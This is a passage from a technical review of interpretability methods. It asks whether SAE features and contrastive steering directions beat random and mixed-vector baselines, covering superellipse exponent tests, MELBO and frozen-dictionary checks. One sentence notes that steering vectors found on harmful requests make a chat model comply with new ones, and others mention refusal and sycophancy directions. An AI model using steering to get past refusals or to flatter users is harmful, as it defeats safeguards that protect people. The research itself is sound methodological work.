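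The researchers read their SAE result as evidence that SAEs don't find the features the model computes with, but a weaker conclusion seems safer. Many SAE features represent something narrow, such as a particular word or a kind of punctuation, and a model could use such a feature as a unit and still respond to it much less than to a change of language. The features most active on a Mandarin prompt might also represent its characters or topic instead of the language itself. Comparing the sizes of the model's responses partly ranks concepts by importance, which is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's test compares learned vectors, including SAE vectors, with mixtures of those same vectors.

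### Random pushes that look meaningful

Researchers usually test what a vector does by pushing the model's activations along it, reading the resulting text and describing the change. They can find a consistent effect this way even when the direction is meaningless.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character and the personas users ask it to play. They selected SAE features that were often active at the boundaries between turns or on the words "you" and "I". They pushed each feature in both directions at every token, by twice its highest observed activation, and generated 72 outputs per feature from twelve prompts. A second language model compared these with unpushed outputs and marked the ones that showed the feature's effect. The three sets of prompts and two directions gave six groups of twelve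 outputs. A feature passed if at least ten outputs in each of two groups showed the effect.

The team then put 50 isotropic random directions per layer through the same procedure, with push sizes drawn from those of the real features. Of these random directions, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. The pushes were strong enough that most random directions at layers 9 and 17 changed the text in a consistent, describable way. Misreading doesn't explain the result, because the judge agreed closely with human readers (92% accuracy).

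The kind of effect distinguished the two groups better. The team sorted all the passing directions into classes by their effect on the text. The table gives the share of each group in the main classes, and a direction can belong to more than one class.

| Effect | SAE features, layers 9 / 17 / 22 | Random directions, layers 9 / 17 / 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Different effects on different prompts, or too weak to classify | 26% / 26% / 21% | 69% / 77% / 85% |
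| More vivid, literary narration | 25% / 16% / 15% | 0% / 3% / 0% |
| Change of tone | 5% / 21% / 18% | 8% / 10% / 5% |
| A recurring theme, such as animals | 2% / 11% / 21% | 3% / 0% / 5% |
| Assistant-like behaviour | 7% / 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The last row covers features that produce assistant-like behaviour, such as making a persona admit to being an AI or comment on its task instead of playing the role. Danilov and colleagues stress that no random direction did this. But few real features did either, at 8 of 108, 5 of 225 and 2 of 196 across the three layers. If the random directions that passed had produced assistant-like behaviour at the same rates, the chance of seeing none would still have been 6% at layer 9 and about 40% at the other two layers combined. The narrative class gives stronger evidence. At the real features' rates, about 17 of the 86 passing random directions should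 have made the text more literary, but only one did.

Even this comparison favours the real features, because the team selected them for being active in conversations with assistants, personas and story characters, and did not select the isotropic directions this way. Comparing the real features with other SAE features, or with differences between activations on conversations and stories, would be a harder test of whether the assistant-related effects are specific to these vectors.

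For eleven of the narrative features, whose removal made the model sound more like an assistant, the team did use a stronger control. They measured how far pushing along each feature moved later activations along a contrastive direction from assistant to persona. A vector can move activations along this direction just by being aligned with it, so they also pushed along 40 random vectors from the same SAE and fitted a line predicting the movement from the alignment. They counted only movement beyond this prediction. At each feature's best layer, the excess was between 1.0 and 3.7 times the random vectors' standard deviation around the line.

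An excess of 3.7 standard deviations is impressive, but if the deviations follow a bell curve, around one in six random vectors would exceed 1.0 standard deviation, even without choosing the best layer. The team's very small p-values don't show whether a feature stands out from random vectors. They test whether its effect is consistent across 40 prompts, and a random vector that happens to lie well off the line would often be just as consistent.

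### Labels that hold at one strength

The kind of effect can also change with the size of the perturbation. The main example in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) is a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that activates most strongly on texts containing phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The natural label is "AI disclaimer", which implies that adding the feature should produce more disclaimers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model about its identity 96 times at each of five strengths. The average activation on the prompts had a length of about 1,577.

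| Push along the feature | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding the feature removed disclaimers. At +500, the model often wrote like a philosopher instead, pondering "the nature of thought". A researcher who only subtracted the feature would have seen disclaimers decline and taken that as confirmation of the label.

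This result is harder to interpret because the push also degraded the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without a push. The usual check for broken text, which looks for very short outputs and immediate repetition, flagged none of these answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a clearer example in Gemma-2-2B, where 89% of the answers stayed intact. Subtracting a similar feature in that model cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. They screened 50 features in Qwen for similar switches and found no convincing new case, but Qwen's text was usually already breaking down at the strengths needed to change its style. It is therefore unknown how often labels fail in this way.

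They also tested whether one kind of damage was specific to the learned vectors. When they subtracted the disclaimer feature and two others together, Qwen sometimes answered requests for recipes or instructions with the right layout but meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs. For comparison, they pushed the activation along 50 isotropic random directions, changing its length and angle by nearly the same amount, and the codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 outputs. With only one of the three features, at a similar disturbance, they appeared in 1 of 90.

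The joint effect is very unlikely to be chance, although four of the seven cases came from one recipe prompt. This test can't distinguish the single feature's effect from noise, because random directions would produce at least one case in 90 outputs about 20% of the time.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested five other sets of three features from the same dictionary. These features were active on ordinary requests, and each set matched the original in total length and near-perpendicularity. None of the five sets produced the codes in 360 outputs, although all of them caused more repetition and other obvious breakdown than the original set did. This shows that subtracting just any three active features doesn't produce the codes.

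However, the detector searched for the kinds of code that appear in the original set's outputs. If every strong push breaks the text in a different way, a detector built around one push will rarely fire for another. A fairer procedure would build a detector for each comparison set in the same way, or use the features' labels to set the expected pattern before generating any text. Codes in a soup recipe would have been hard to predict from a label about disclaimers or philosophy.

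### Vectors that steer but never activate

Removing an SAE vector and adding it can give conflicting results even when the vector points in exactly the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstructs them, and in training it kept 22 and dropped the rest. Bal trained two SAEs on the eight-dimensional activations, a good one and a deliberately poor one. Bal then paired each true feature with the SAE vector closest to it, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if their cosine was at least 0.90.

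For each pair, Bal presented the feature on its own, set the matched SAE value to zero and measured the change in the reconstruction. With the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched values were already zero, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Only one of these 17 features had passed the cosine test, although the abstract describes them as 77% of the features that passed. They are 77% of all the matched pairs. In a more controlled rerun, which gives a better estimate, the matched value was always zero for 3 of 18 recovered features with the poor SAE and 2 of 22 with the good one.

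Both failures in the good SAE have the same cause. The network stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single vector for that line. Because the SAE's activations can't be negative, this vector activates for feature 1 but never for feature 8. Its alignment with feature 8 is almost exactly −1, which counts as a near-perfect match if one ignores the sign.

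Removing the vector's value therefore has no effect on feature 8. But when Bal added a negative multiple of the vector, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other outputs. In all five such cases in the two SAEs, removal had no effect, while addition had a strong, specific effect.

The network does use this direction for feature 8, but the SAE fails to read it. Subtracting (v·h)v from the activation would have shown this, because it removes the activation's component along v whether that component is positive or negative. Setting the SAE's value to zero removes only what the SAE detects. To test a direction rather than an SAE's reading of it, researchers should edit the activation itself and report pushes along v and −v separately.

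Bal also tried the procedure on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using contrastive directions for 83 concepts in place of known features and a lower cosine threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a close enough SAE vector, and one of those vectors never activated on the concept's prompts. Across the seven, removing the vector typically changed the concept's own words 1.6 times as much as other concepts' words (confidence interval 0.05 to 5.3). The effect was far less specific than in the toy network, but seven cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

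### Following the meaning or the answer letter

Contrastive directions can also represent something other than the intended concept, as with the sycophancy vector that may partly have represented saying "No". In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured a similar confusion by changing the answer format while keeping the direction fixed. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a situation as taboo, normal or expected. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they built contrastive directions between these judgements from multiple-choice prompts where A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

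With the original letters, pushing along the directions raised the score of the intended answer over its alternative by 4.63 more than isotropic pushes of equal length did. This would pass a test of size, but it doesn't show whether the pushes act on the letter or on its meaning. The team then reassigned the letters, so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo. The same pushes still favoured the original letters, by 3.07, and moved the score for the intended meaning by 0.97 in the wrong direction. In all five reassignments, the effect on the original letter was larger than the effect on the meaning.

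A small part of each direction produced almost all of the measured effect. Gao and colleagues computed which changes to the activation most affect the model's preference between answer letters, then split each direction into the part made up of those changes and the remainder. The first part had 15% of the squared length and kept 96% of the effect on the original letters, while the remainder had 85% of the squared length and kept 1% of the effect. When they built the directions from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98%.

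Better random directions wouldn't expose this problem, because they only show how much an unrelated direction changes the score. Here, the answer letters and their meanings changed together in the examples, and both raise the score. Reassigning the letters separates the two, and some directions pass this test. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the directions followed the meaning under all five reassignments. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the directions followed the letters in three of the models and the meaning in Qwen.

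Even a correct multiple-choice result may not carry over to ordinary text. Gao and colleagues tested published contrastive directions in two Llama 2 models, using both multiple-choice scores and written answers, which three language models graded. The refusal direction greatly raised the multiple-choice score but produced no clear change in the written answers. The sycophancy direction slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers clearly more sycophantic. Whether a direction appears to do what its label implies can therefore depend on which output the researcher measures.

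## Testing learned vectors against mixtures of themselves

A learned vector can affect a model more than every family of random directions because it lies in an important subspace, where any other direction would have worked as well. To rule this out, researchers can compare learned vectors with their own mixtures. A mixture of two vectors lies in the plane they span, so if it has a weaker effect, the reason can't be that it points into a part of activation space where the model is less sensitive. If the two vectors are only one of many ways to describe an important plane, mixtures should affect the model as much as the vectors do. But if later layers respond to each vector separately and suppress small amounts of it, a mixture should need a larger perturbation to have the same effect.

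*Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, a post, compares 500 SAE vectors with 500 random directions in GPT-2 Small. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the amount along a direction with its mean at the 16 places where that amount was largest. This changed the output so much more for SAE vectors that a single cut-off separated nearly all of them from the random directions. In a comment, a reader asked whether an average of several SAE vectors would look any different from one, since the vectors might "live in an interesting subspace without the particular direction being meaningful".

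Reconstruction quality can't show whether a model uses the learned vectors or mixtures of them. Suppose the columns of a matrix W are k perpendicular unit vectors, and we reconstruct an activation h as WWᵀh. If we replace the vectors with mixtures WQ, where Q is any rotation, the reconstruction becomes WQQᵀWᵀh, which is the same because QQᵀ is the identity. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses this equality to show that reconstruction identifies a subspace but not the features within it. An SAE's sparsity penalty does distinguish between rotations, but it favors the one that describes the activations with the fewest vectors, regardless of how later layers use those activations.

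### Rotating a whole basis

Rotating a basis replaces every vector with a mixture of all of them. When Bau and colleagues did this to AlexNet's neurons, most of the concept detectors disappeared. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the experiment on two later image classifiers, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 (in its residual blocks), and found that the share of interpretable units instead tended to rise as the basis rotated away from the network's own axes.

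De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough rotation test for language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They tested whether the raw coordinates of the residual stream are special in 12 models. Using 627 sentences, they matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching. The average correlation was 0.27 for raw coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the raw coordinates had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. They also matched linguistic properties and human brain responses better than rotated coordinates did.

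De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It matched better than the raw coordinates in every model on every target, usually by a much larger margin than the raw coordinates had over random rotations. Without this comparison, the raw coordinates' consistent advantage over random rotations could have suggested that they were close to the right basis. They also excluded the first token of each sentence, because its activation vectors were orders of magnitude longer than the others and inflated the results.

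This experiment measures correlations, so it tests what one can read from the coordinates, not what the model uses. A version that perturbs activations needs pushes large enough to leave the activation plateau, because the average effect of tiny pushes is the same for every orthonormal basis.

### Sweeping from one vector to another

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published such a test. It works on two learned directions at a time:

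1. Choose two directions with an alignment between −0.1 and 0.1. Remove the part of each that lies along the activation h, then make the two perpendicular. Call the results d₁ and d₂.
2. Form the mixture cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. At φ = 0° this is d₁, at 90° it is d₂, and at 45° it contains equal amounts of both.
3. Rotate h towards the mixture by an increasing angle α, and record how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. Take the median over 30 short pieces of web text.
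4. Find the smallest α at which this distance reaches half the lower of the two maximum responses along d₁ and d₂. This is where the plateau breaks.
5. Repeat for many values of φ and fit a curve through the breaking points.

The limit on alignment matters because making two similar directions perpendicular changes at least one of them a lot. When two directions have an alignment of 0.1, the adjusted direction still has an alignment above 0.99 with the original. The limit excluded 210 of the 528 possible pairs of contrastive directions.

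To interpret the curve, let x and y be the lengths of the push along d₁ and d₂. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response has the form

response = G(w₁|x|^p + w₂|y|^p),

where w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to the two directions and G is a function of the sum, which can be flat at first and then steep. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed value. If it breaks at length a along d₁ alone and at length b along d₂ alone, the breaking points for all mixtures satisfy

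(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1.

This curve is a superellipse. It is a diamond for p = 1 and an ellipse for p = 2, and it approaches a rectangle as p grows.

### What the exponent measures

Dividing x by a and y by b removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions. For p = 2, the curve is then a circle, so every direction in the plane breaks the plateau at the same rescaled length. Any other pair of directions that is perpendicular in these rescaled units would give the same circle, so the curve doesn't identify the two the researcher started from.

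For p = 4, a push of length 1 along either vector makes the sum 1. A push of length 1 along the even mixture has 0.71 of its length along each, and the sum is 0.71⁴ + 0.71⁴, or about 0.5. The mixture therefore hasn't broken the plateau yet. In general, the even mixture reaches the curve when x/a and y/b both equal some value t with 2t^p = 1, so t = 2^(−1/p). Its length is √2 · t, which gives

extra length factor = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

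The factor is 1 at p = 2, 1.06 at p = 2.42 and 1.19 at p = 4. It can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. The formula applies to the sine of the rotation angle, so if both directions break the plateau at 30 degrees and p is 2.42, the even mixture breaks it at about 32 degrees.

A plateau by itself doesn't raise p. If the model suppressed all small pushes equally, the response would depend only on the length of the push, and p would be 2 however flat the plateau was. p exceeds 2 when the model suppresses the amount along each direction separately. For example, suppose a push of length x along d₁ moves the later activation by x^k, and a push of length y along d₂ moves it by y^k at right angles to the first movement. The total distance is √(x^(2k) + y^(2k)), so p = 2k. A linear response has k = 1 and p = 2. A p of 2.42 corresponds to k of about 1.2, a mild threshold. Sharp, independent thresholds would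 produce a much larger p.

### Six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the test at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. In one example, they combined a contrastive direction for wealth with one for gender and got p = 2.40. Pushing along a mixture of the two produced text about a poor woman, so the combination is meaningful. The table gives the results for all six kinds of direction, including MELBO directions, which come from a search for pushes with a large effect on later activations. The last column applies the formula above to the mean.

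| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE vectors | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result is clear, and the SAE interval also lies above all three baselines. The MELBO evidence is weaker because its interval overlaps the baseline intervals. A few pairs with large exponents raise the contrastive mean. The median contrastive exponent is 2.30, which implies an extra push of 4.6%.

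These differences are small compared with the error of a single fit. The measured points typically lie up to 2% away from the fitted curve, so one pair of directions provides little evidence. The evidence comes from averaging over hundreds of pairs, 318 of them contrastive. These pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same 33 directions, so the researchers rightly computed the intervals by resampling directions instead of pairs.

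Two of the three baselines are less informative than the third because they couldn't have come out far from 2. A mixture of two perpendicular isotropic random directions is itself an isotropic random direction, so on average the plateau must break at the same length for every mixing angle, even in a model that responds very selectively to its features. The same is nearly true of the random differences. Each one is the average of 30 differences between activations on unrelated texts, so it behaves much like a draw from a normal distribution, and mixing two such draws gives a third of the same kind. These two baselines still check that the fitting procedure is unbiased.

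Principal components are a real test because a mixture of two components is not a component. Their exponent of 2.03 shows that pointing along the axes of greatest variance isn't enough for a direction to outperform a mixture. A stricter control would be contrastive directions computed with balanced sign flips, which keep the prompts and the method but remove the concept.

The contrastive result holds in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, Mistral and Aya families. In Gemma, it also held when adding the directions instead of rotating, measuring KL, halving or doubling the threshold, and starting from Chinese text or computer code. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these variations. The SAE and MELBO results have not been replicated in this way.

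### Turning the vectors away from the concept

If the exponent p reflects a property of the contrastive directions, it should fall as they become less accurate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 contrastive pairs and tilted each direction by an angle θ towards a random perpendicular one. They made each pair perpendicular again, refitted the curve, and averaged over four random choices. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 at θ = 0° to about 2.0 at 90°.

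So the exponent p depends on alignment with the contrastive directions, but the sweep doesn't show that these are the best directions nearby. Almost any tilt towards a random direction leads away from every feature, whereas a tilt towards a better estimate of the same concept, perhaps one built from more varied prompts, might raise p.

Rotating the axes within the plane of d₁ and d₂ would test the basis more directly. After a 45-degree rotation, the old mixtures become the new axes, and the old vectors become the new mixtures. If p was 2.42 before the rotation and the response is the same for pushes in opposite directions, an even mixture of the new axes should break the plateau about 6% sooner than the axes, which corresponds to p ≈ 1.7. A value below 2 for the vectors a method proposed would indicate that their mixtures are closer to the model's units than the vectors are.

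### A network whose features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a small network described in Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). The network's input is a long list of features, two of which are on, plus random noise, and its task is to return the list without the noise. The list has 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 entries, but the hidden layer has only 1,024 neurons, so the network has to process the features in superposition.

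Each hidden neuron applies the function tanh(x)³, which is almost flat around zero, so small inputs barely affect the neuron's output, and levels off for large inputs. Vaintrob chose it mainly because it makes the theory tractable, and expects more common functions to behave similarly but less cleanly. For the perturbation test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the connections randomly to −1, 0 or 1 instead of training them, and tuned only a few settings, such as the strength of the input and output.

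Pushing along pairs of inactive true features gave typical exponents between 3 and 3.4, with the highest values in the most crowded network. The exponents fell towards 2 as the directions turned away from the features. In one example with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features and at 4.70 along their even mixture. By the formula above, this increase of about 12% implies an exponent of about 3.

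When the directions had an alignment of 0.8 with the true features, the exponent was only 2.3 to 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore suggest that the values measured in language models are lower bounds, because contrastive directions are imperfect copies of the true features. They put little weight on the exact numbers from this network, since it is so different from a language model. Their suggestion is possible, but an exponent of 2.3 could equally come from accurate directions in a model with only mild thresholds.

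The toy example also shows that an exponent measured on pairs doesn't carry over to larger mixtures. If the same power law held for all 8,192 features at once, with p = 2.91, the value fitted to one pair, a random push would have to be about 3.5 times as long as a push along a feature to break the plateau, or around 15. The measured length was 5.93, only 1.4 times as long as a push along a feature.

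The network does not test what happens when features overlap in the space where researchers push. This case is important because researchers push a language model's activations in the residual stream, where features are thought to overlap. The network's features are the coordinates of its input, so they are exactly perpendicular in the space where the researchers push, and there are only as many features as dimensions. Superposition occurs in the hidden layer instead.

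### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret their result as evidence of feature-specific error correction, which preserves features and suppresses mixtures, as the theory of computation in superposition requires. Their measurements more directly support the weaker claim that, in the planes they tested, the model responds to the learned directions sooner than to even mixtures of them.

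This claim needs one more check, because a quadratic response can produce the same result. In the rescaled units, a general quadratic response depends on x² + y² + 2cxy, where c is positive if pushes along the two directions reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel. The even mixture then breaks the plateau at a length of 1/√(1 + c). With c = −0.11, this length is 1.06, the same as for p = 2.42, although the quadratic response has no thresholds for individual directions.

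Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used only positive amounts of both directions, so their sweep can't distinguish a quadratic response from a power law for a single pair. Mixing d₁ with −d₂ would distinguish them, because that mixture breaks the plateau about 5% sooner than the pure directions if the response is quadratic with c = −0.11, but 6% later, like the mixture of d₁ with d₂, if it follows the power law with p = 2.42.

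The baselines don't remove this concern. Random directions and principal components have arbitrary signs, so positive and negative values of c should cancel across pairs. Although the signs of contrastive directions and SAE vectors are not arbitrary, there is no obvious reason why c should be negative for most of them. For the language directions, c should tend to be positive, since they all lead away from English.

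Plateaus could come from error correction or from general robustness acquired in training. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that such robustness wouldn't account for the exponents, and robustness that was equal in all directions would indeed give p = 2. But training could also have made the model less robust along directions that matter often in text, without any mechanism for computing in superposition.

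A third possible cause is a pull back towards the region of real activations, which may be a curved surface. A contrastive direction points from one group of real activations towards another, but a mixture may not point towards anything that occurs in text. The mixture would then need a longer push even if the model had no special directions. If this is the cause, the exponent should be larger for concepts that rarely occur together, such as Japanese and Haskell, than for concepts that combine easily. Wealth and gender combine easily, but their exponent of 2.40 is above the contrastive median. This is slight evidence against the explanation. Sorting all 318 pairs by how often their concepts occur together would be a better test.

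Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high exponent and found some with p above 2 that didn't otherwise behave like features. They describe these experiments as preliminary and haven't published the details, but they conclude that a high exponent is probably necessary for a feature and not sufficient. A result of p ≈ 2 is therefore more informative about a learned basis than p > 2, provided the fit is precise enough to rule out an exponent slightly above 2.

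A later post, *In search of natural features*, reports a similar outcome with a different score. The score measures whether an MLP layer amplifies a direction more when the activation already has a large component along it, as a layer with thresholds would. In GPT-2 Small, SAE vectors scored higher than ordinary activations, which scored higher than random directions. But searches for the highest-scoring directions, started from more than 100,000 tokens, always ended at one of four directions. These were associated with the word "the", whitespace, fragments of words and abstract nouns. SAE vectors were not close to local maxima, and the researcher suspects that most of the maxima aren't features in the usual sense.

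The researcher also tried to repeat the pair test in the larger GPT-2 XL, using directions with extreme scores. The plateau's outline was far from circular and had dents. A superellipse with p above 2 bulges outward and has no dents, so this result isn't a replication. It still shows that the model can respond very unevenly within a plane whose axes may not be features. The researcher adds that principal components may explain part of the effect.

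### SAE vectors that look random but beat their mixtures

In the earlier comparison with contrastive directions, SAE vectors left the plateau at about the same angles as random differences did, but in the mixture test they have an exponent above 2. These results are compatible because the first test measures how soon a push takes effect, whereas the second divides by each vector's own breaking length and so measures only whether a mixture needs a longer push.

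For example, suppose two SAE vectors and a typical random direction all break the plateau at 40 degrees, so the first test does not distinguish the SAE vectors from random directions. If the even mixture of the two SAE vectors breaks the plateau at 42 degrees, the exponent is still about 2.3. By contrast, two principal components might break the plateau very early, and their mixture equally early, which would give them a large effect but an exponent of 2.

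The two experiments also used different SAE vectors. The earlier one included randomly picked vectors, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used only the 33 that were most active across 10,000 short web texts, all from one SAE of about 16,000 vectors at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. *In search of natural features* describes their paper as among the first strong evidence that SAE features are natural to the model, but 33 unusually active vectors can't establish this for the SAE's other vectors.

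However, by the same reasoning as for two vectors, an even mixture of k equally sensitive, perpendicular vectors should need a push k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as one vector alone. For k = 200 and p = 2.28, this is 1.38. A difference between two real activations may well mix a couple of hundred features, so if SAE vectors were the model's units, they should have left the plateau clearly sooner than random differences did, but they did not. The power law may fail for large mixtures, as it does in the toy network. The random differences may also contain a few features with much stronger effects than a typical SAE vector, or the 33 vectors may be unrepresentative. Mixing 2, 10 and 100 vectors from the same SAE, and comparing each mixture with its own components, would show whether the relative length of push needed keeps growing as more vectors are mixed.

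## How the choice of basis can flatter a method

A learned basis can beat its baselines because of how researchers found it, or because the baselines were weak. A search for directions with large effects will return such directions whether or not the model uses them. An algorithm that can combine tens of thousands of vectors, or apply unrestricted nonlinear transformations to activation space, can succeed even if the individual vectors are meaningless. In all of these cases, the measurements can be correct and the comparison can look fair.

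### Directions chosen for their effect

MELBO, short for mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors, searches for steering vectors without labelled examples. It adds a vector of fixed length to the activations at an early layer and adjusts the vector until the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. Deep causal transcoding, its successor, fits a small network to the whole relation between pushes and their effects. If θ is the push and Δ(θ) is the average change in the later activations, it looks for directions v_i and u_i such that

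Δ(θ) ≈ Σ α_i · σ(v_i·θ) · u_i.

Each v_i is a direction to push along, u_i is the direction in which the later activations then move, α_i is the strength of the link, and σ is a fixed function. With an exponential σ, the fit is close to MELBO's search. With a linear σ and perpendicular directions, the best v_i are singular vectors of the matrix of derivatives. A tiny push along the first of these has the largest effect of any push that size, much like the top eigenvector of F.

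Measuring how far these directions move later activations therefore only checks that the optimisation worked. Even in a network with random weights, the same search would find directions that move later activations further than isotropic ones do. Better evidence comes from an outcome that the search didn't use. For example, a search on one set of harmful requests can produce vectors that make a chat model comply with new requests. This shows that the vectors' effect on behaviour generalises, but not that the model uses them without intervention. Supporters of these methods can reply that they want to find behaviour that ordinary text doesn't trigger. An SAE isn't trained to represent features that are never active in its training data, so searching for directions by their effect may find features that it misses.

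The Local Interaction Basis has a similar problem, since it drops directions that the next layer doesn't use. Across five networks trained on modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 14 directions in the middle layer's principal components that seemed irrelevant to later computation, compared with three in their own basis. Their method selects against these directions, so this result mostly confirms that the selection worked.

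Their image classifier, which sorts small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, provides better evidence. In each layer, the method put most of the distinction between animals and vehicles into a single direction without using labels for either group. Reading along that direction in the final layer separated the two groups almost as well as the classifier's own output did (0.932 against 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers set each image's value along the direction to the average for its true group, accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The edit supplies information from the labels, so some improvement is expected if the description is right. But the network could benefit only if its later layers respond to that direction as the description implies.

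When a method is trained to have a property, failing a test of that property is more informative than passing it. Bushnaq and colleagues rotated their basis so that few directions in one layer would affect each direction in the next. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80% to 95% of these interactions before the model's loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. But they could remove almost the same share with principal components. Similarly, training end-to-end SAEs on the model's output didn't give their vectors larger effects than those of ordinary SAEs.

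A method can still use effects in training, as long as the test measures something else or the baseline has had the same opportunity to optimise. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes SAEs whose features looked meaningful but didn't have the intended effects when the researchers intervened on them. The researchers argue that causality should be part of how a method identifies features. With a modified training objective, they found features with predictable effects, which they present as a proof of concept.

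### Giving the baseline the same search

Giving a random baseline the same search as the method can be simple. If the method keeps the best 10 of 1,000 candidates, the researcher draws 1,000 random candidates and keeps the best 10 by the same rule. If the method uses gradient descent, the researcher can run the same number of steps from the same number of starting points, either inside a random subspace or in a network with random weights.

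*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Levinson looked for groups of SAE vectors in Gemma-2-9B that together represent a mixture of several states, such as first, second and third person. A mixture of three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, with one pure state at each corner. Levinson grouped 16,384 vectors by their geometry and selected 13 groups whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or, for four states, a tetrahedron. For comparison, Levinson grouped the vectors at random and kept the three groups that passed the same geometric screen.

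Levinson then pushed activations towards each corner, and a second language model judged whether the new text matched that corner's description. Eight of the real groups had clear enough descriptions for this test, and their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419. The random groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. Only one real group scored higher than the best random one, so Levinson doesn't treat most of the steering scores as confirmation.

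A test that didn't push activations separated the real groups from the random ones better. Levinson checked whether an activation's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the group's best single vector did. Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of the three random groups did. But even if random groups passed as often as real ones, all three would fail nearly a quarter of the time. The random groups also contained more vectors (17 to 51 each, compared with 4 to 26 in the real groups), so the two kinds of group differed in size as well as in how they were formed.

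### Nearly random dictionaries that edit as well as trained ones

An SAE dictionary offers so many vectors that some combination may work in almost any test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well an SAE can do when training can't freely choose its vectors. They trained SAEs with 73,728 vectors on a layer of Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 dimensions, and compared them with three restricted versions:

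- A frozen decoder keeps the dictionary vectors at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each vector is active and how strongly.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each dictionary vector move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder keeps random rules for when each vector activates, and training adjusts the activation thresholds and the dictionary vectors.

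They tested causal editing with RAVEL, a benchmark about facts. For example, a model might store the facts that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The researcher encodes the activation for "Paris" with the SAE, then uses a mask trained to select which feature values to replace with those for "Tokyo". If the target fact is the country, a successful edit makes the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

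Trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher activity levels. At 160 active features per token, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72. Fully frozen dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that causal editing alone can't distinguish learned representations from a large collection of random vectors.

This conclusion is too strong for the fully frozen dictionaries. An edit that does nothing changes no target facts and preserves all the others, so it should score 0.5. One of the baselines in Llama-3-8B comes close to this case. Its training failed and it explained none of the variance in the activations, but it still scored 0.485. In Gemma, the frozen dictionaries improved on 0.5 by between a third and a half as much as the trained SAEs did. Across three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version scored significantly higher than versions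 with a frozen encoder or decoder in 20 of 24 comparisons.

In six comparisons, it never scored significantly higher than the soft-frozen version. But each comparison used three training runs per version, and scores at this layer of Gemma varied so much between runs that the comparisons could easily miss a true gap of 0.05. In the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only about 0.51 and 0.53, so there was little editing success to compare.

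The soft-frozen vectors are also less random than the cosine of 0.8 suggests. If r is the starting vector, training can turn it into

w = 0.8·r + 0.6·u,

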